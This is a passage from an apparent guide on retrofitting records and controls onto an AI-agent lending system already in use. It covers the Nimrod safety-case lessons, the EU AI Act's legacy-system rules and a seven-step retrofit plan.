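How much work revalidation takes depends mostly on whether the lender can test a claim on old cases or has to wait for new ones. The time logs from the 171 projects include the time spent checking each fix, but they include no regulator's approval or month-long trial.

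Hidden routes, dependent users and restrictive contracts mostly appear after release, a period for which the study has no data. The argument for them relies on plausible reasoning and a few accounts, such as the one by Guda and colleagues.

Adding controls late also has advantages. The team has thousands of real applications to replay, knows which questions auditors ask, and is less likely to build for a standard that later changes. A lender should weigh these advantages against the difficulties separately for each component. The advantages matter least for records.

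### A safety case for an old aircraft

An organisation can also write its first assurance case for a system that has already run for years. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is a warning of how this can go wrong. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined the safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up with a Ministry of Defence team.

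The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Haddon-Cave called the result archaeology because staff searched old design documents for proof that the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for gaps in its safety.

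The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case missed the danger that destroyed XV230. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* quotes the finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a duct and from a modification for air-to-air refuelling, and that the loss would then have been avoided. By that finding, they could have found the fault despite starting late.

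A long record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a lender's identity check has handled 109,500 cases in three years, with no forged document known to have got through. By the 3/n rule, this would put the failure rate below 1 in 36,500, provided the lender would have noticed every failure. If it would have noticed only one in a hundred, the same record puts the rate below 1 in 365. A past record is also not evidence about how a system will perform in new conditions, such as when forgeries improve or an aircraft is modified.

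Age can add risks. In *XV230 Chapter 13*, UKMAMS OBA's copy of part of the Review, Haddon-Cave judged that the ageing fleet needed more care and vigilance, but that the Ministry's organisation was giving it less. As an AI system ages, it accumulates forgotten permissions, temporary scripts and prompts whose purpose nobody remembers.

The Nimrod case does not prove that late safety cases are usually worse than early ones. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) also blamed excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and audits that looked only at process, any of which could spoil the safety case for a new aircraft. The fault that a long service record most encourages is assuming in advance that the system is safe.

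Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the accompanying principles, including that such a case should be succinct, proportionate and written by the organisation itself. Before anyone collects documents, a lender can apply the idea by asking its reviewers and complaints staff how the system might already have harmed applicants. The assurance case should then include an answer to each suggestion, with new tests where the old records are inconclusive.

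### High-risk systems already on the EU market

Under Article 111 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, as amended in July 2026, a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the high-risk duties start (2 December 2027 for credit systems) must comply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI apply to both old and new systems.

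The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a vendor can keep supplying new units without further certification as long as the design stays the same. In the amending regulation, the European Union explains that the decisive date is when the first unit lawfully went on the market or into service.

Retrofitting controls might end a system's exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 177* treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and its *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new conformity assessment. Sending every tool call through a new control point could well count as a change of architecture. The rule therefore gives a lender a perverse reason to leave a system without records or controls as it is.

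It is unsettled when adding controls counts as a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that official guidelines should list changes to safeguards and human oversight among those that may alter a system's risks. It also cites general EU product guidance under which a modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. A change that only adds records seems to do neither. The definition of a substantial modification also refers to what the provider planned in the first conformity assessment, but an exempt system may never have had one. If a new assessment is necessary, the product guidance does not require the provider to repeat tests of parts that the change did not affect.

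A lender can avoid most of this uncertainty by finishing the retrofit before 2 December 2027, because the rule covers only changes made from that date on. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* advises companies to document a system's design before the cut-off date and control changes carefully afterwards. The law firm wrote this when the cut-off was August 2026, but the advice applies equally well to the new date. Without a description of the design as it stood on 1 December 2027, a lender could not show that a later version was essentially the same.

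The exemption applies only to duties under the AI Act, so an exempt system may still need the same records as a new one to comply with data protection law or US credit law.

### A retrofit in seven steps

The dates and figures below are illustrations for an identity check that went into use on 1 January 2026 without case identifiers.

**1. Make an inventory.** The team lists every agent, tool, account, access key and script that can affect an applicant. It should compare the list with evidence from outside the design documents, such as network traffic, the credit bureau's bills and the accounts that can open the letter service. For each tool, the team notes who uses its output, whether the tool can carry a case identifier, and what records the contract requires the vendor to supply. It also lists the claims the lender has to prove and marks those it has no evidence for.

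**2. The team restricts what the system can do** before building anything, because removing permissions is quick and reduces the harm the system can do in the meantime. The team withdraws permissions that no task needs. If nobody knows what an account is for, the team can disable it when use is low, with someone ready to restore it, and see what stops working. Some jobs run only once a month or once a year, so a week without failures doesn't prove that an account is unnecessary. The team sends actions that the lender can't yet control, such as automatic rejections, to a person.

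**3. The team routes every action through one control point.** It moves the tools behind the new layer one at a time, starting with those that can do the most harm. The engineers in Guda and colleagues' deployment rewrote all their tools, but that may not be necessary, because a small program called a *wrapper* can accept the case identifier, record it, and then call the old tool as before.

A wrapper works if each request leads to one action that finishes before the tool replies. If the tool saves work for later, combines several applicants' requests or calls other tools itself, the identifier is lost inside the tool, and the engineers have to change the tool itself. Once a tool has moved to the new route, the team cancels its old access keys so that requests can no longer use the old one.

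**4. Parallel run of the new controls.** For two weeks, the new checks record which cases they would have blocked but let them proceed. In that time the system handles 1,400 cases. If the checks would have stopped 70 of them and reviewers find that 60 were legitimate, the team has to correct the checks before switching them on. The lender also has to reopen the other ten, which the old system should not have let through.

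The parallel run should reuse the responses that the live system received, so that no applicant gets a second credit enquiry. Two weeks will include few unusual applications. If one in 200 has a foreign driving licence, the team can expect about seven, but it can add old applications of that kind. A rule with no legitimate exceptions, such as the one against approval without a valid document number, should take effect immediately.

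**5. Recording from a stated date.** The lender announces internally that every case opened from 1 July 2027 will have a complete evidence record. The date should refer to when a case opens, because cases already in progress would have complete records only for their later steps. With 20 referrals a day and up to a week for each, as many as 140 cases could be waiting for a reviewer on 1 July.

The lender keeps the old logs unchanged. On 1 July it can also send a hash of them to an outside witness, although this can't rule out earlier changes.

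**6. Disclose the gap.** By 1 July 2027 the system has handled about 54,600 cases. If one in ten ended in an automatic rejection, some 5,500 people received a refusal that the lender may be unable to explain. The lender should write down what it can and can't establish, for example:

> For cases opened before 1 July 2027, we hold the application, the outcome and the letter. We cannot reliably establish which tool calls and policy versions led to the outcome.

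This statement belongs in the assurance case and in the papers the lender gives its board and auditors. The lender's lawyers should decide whether the lender must also tell a regulator. If an applicant from the earlier period complains, a person should make a new decision on the application and say that the original basis is no longer available. It would be false to rerun the case on the new system and present the result as the original reason.

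**7. Decide whether to replace the system.** The lender should set a date for this decision before the work begins, because people become reluctant to abandon a project after spending money on it. Any of these findings is a strong reason to replace it:

- The team can't close a route around the control point.
- The vendor refuses to fix the model's version or to supply records that a current duty requires.
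- The retrofit would change so much that nearly every claim needs new evidence. Testing a replacement would then cost little more.

A replacement system has no operating history and will contain faults of its own. If it is high-risk and enters service after 2 December 2027, it also gets no exemption in the EU.

Until a replacement is ready, the lender can have the agents prepare each file while a person makes every decision. It would need ten reviewers instead of two to give all 100 daily cases the 42 minutes that referred cases now get.
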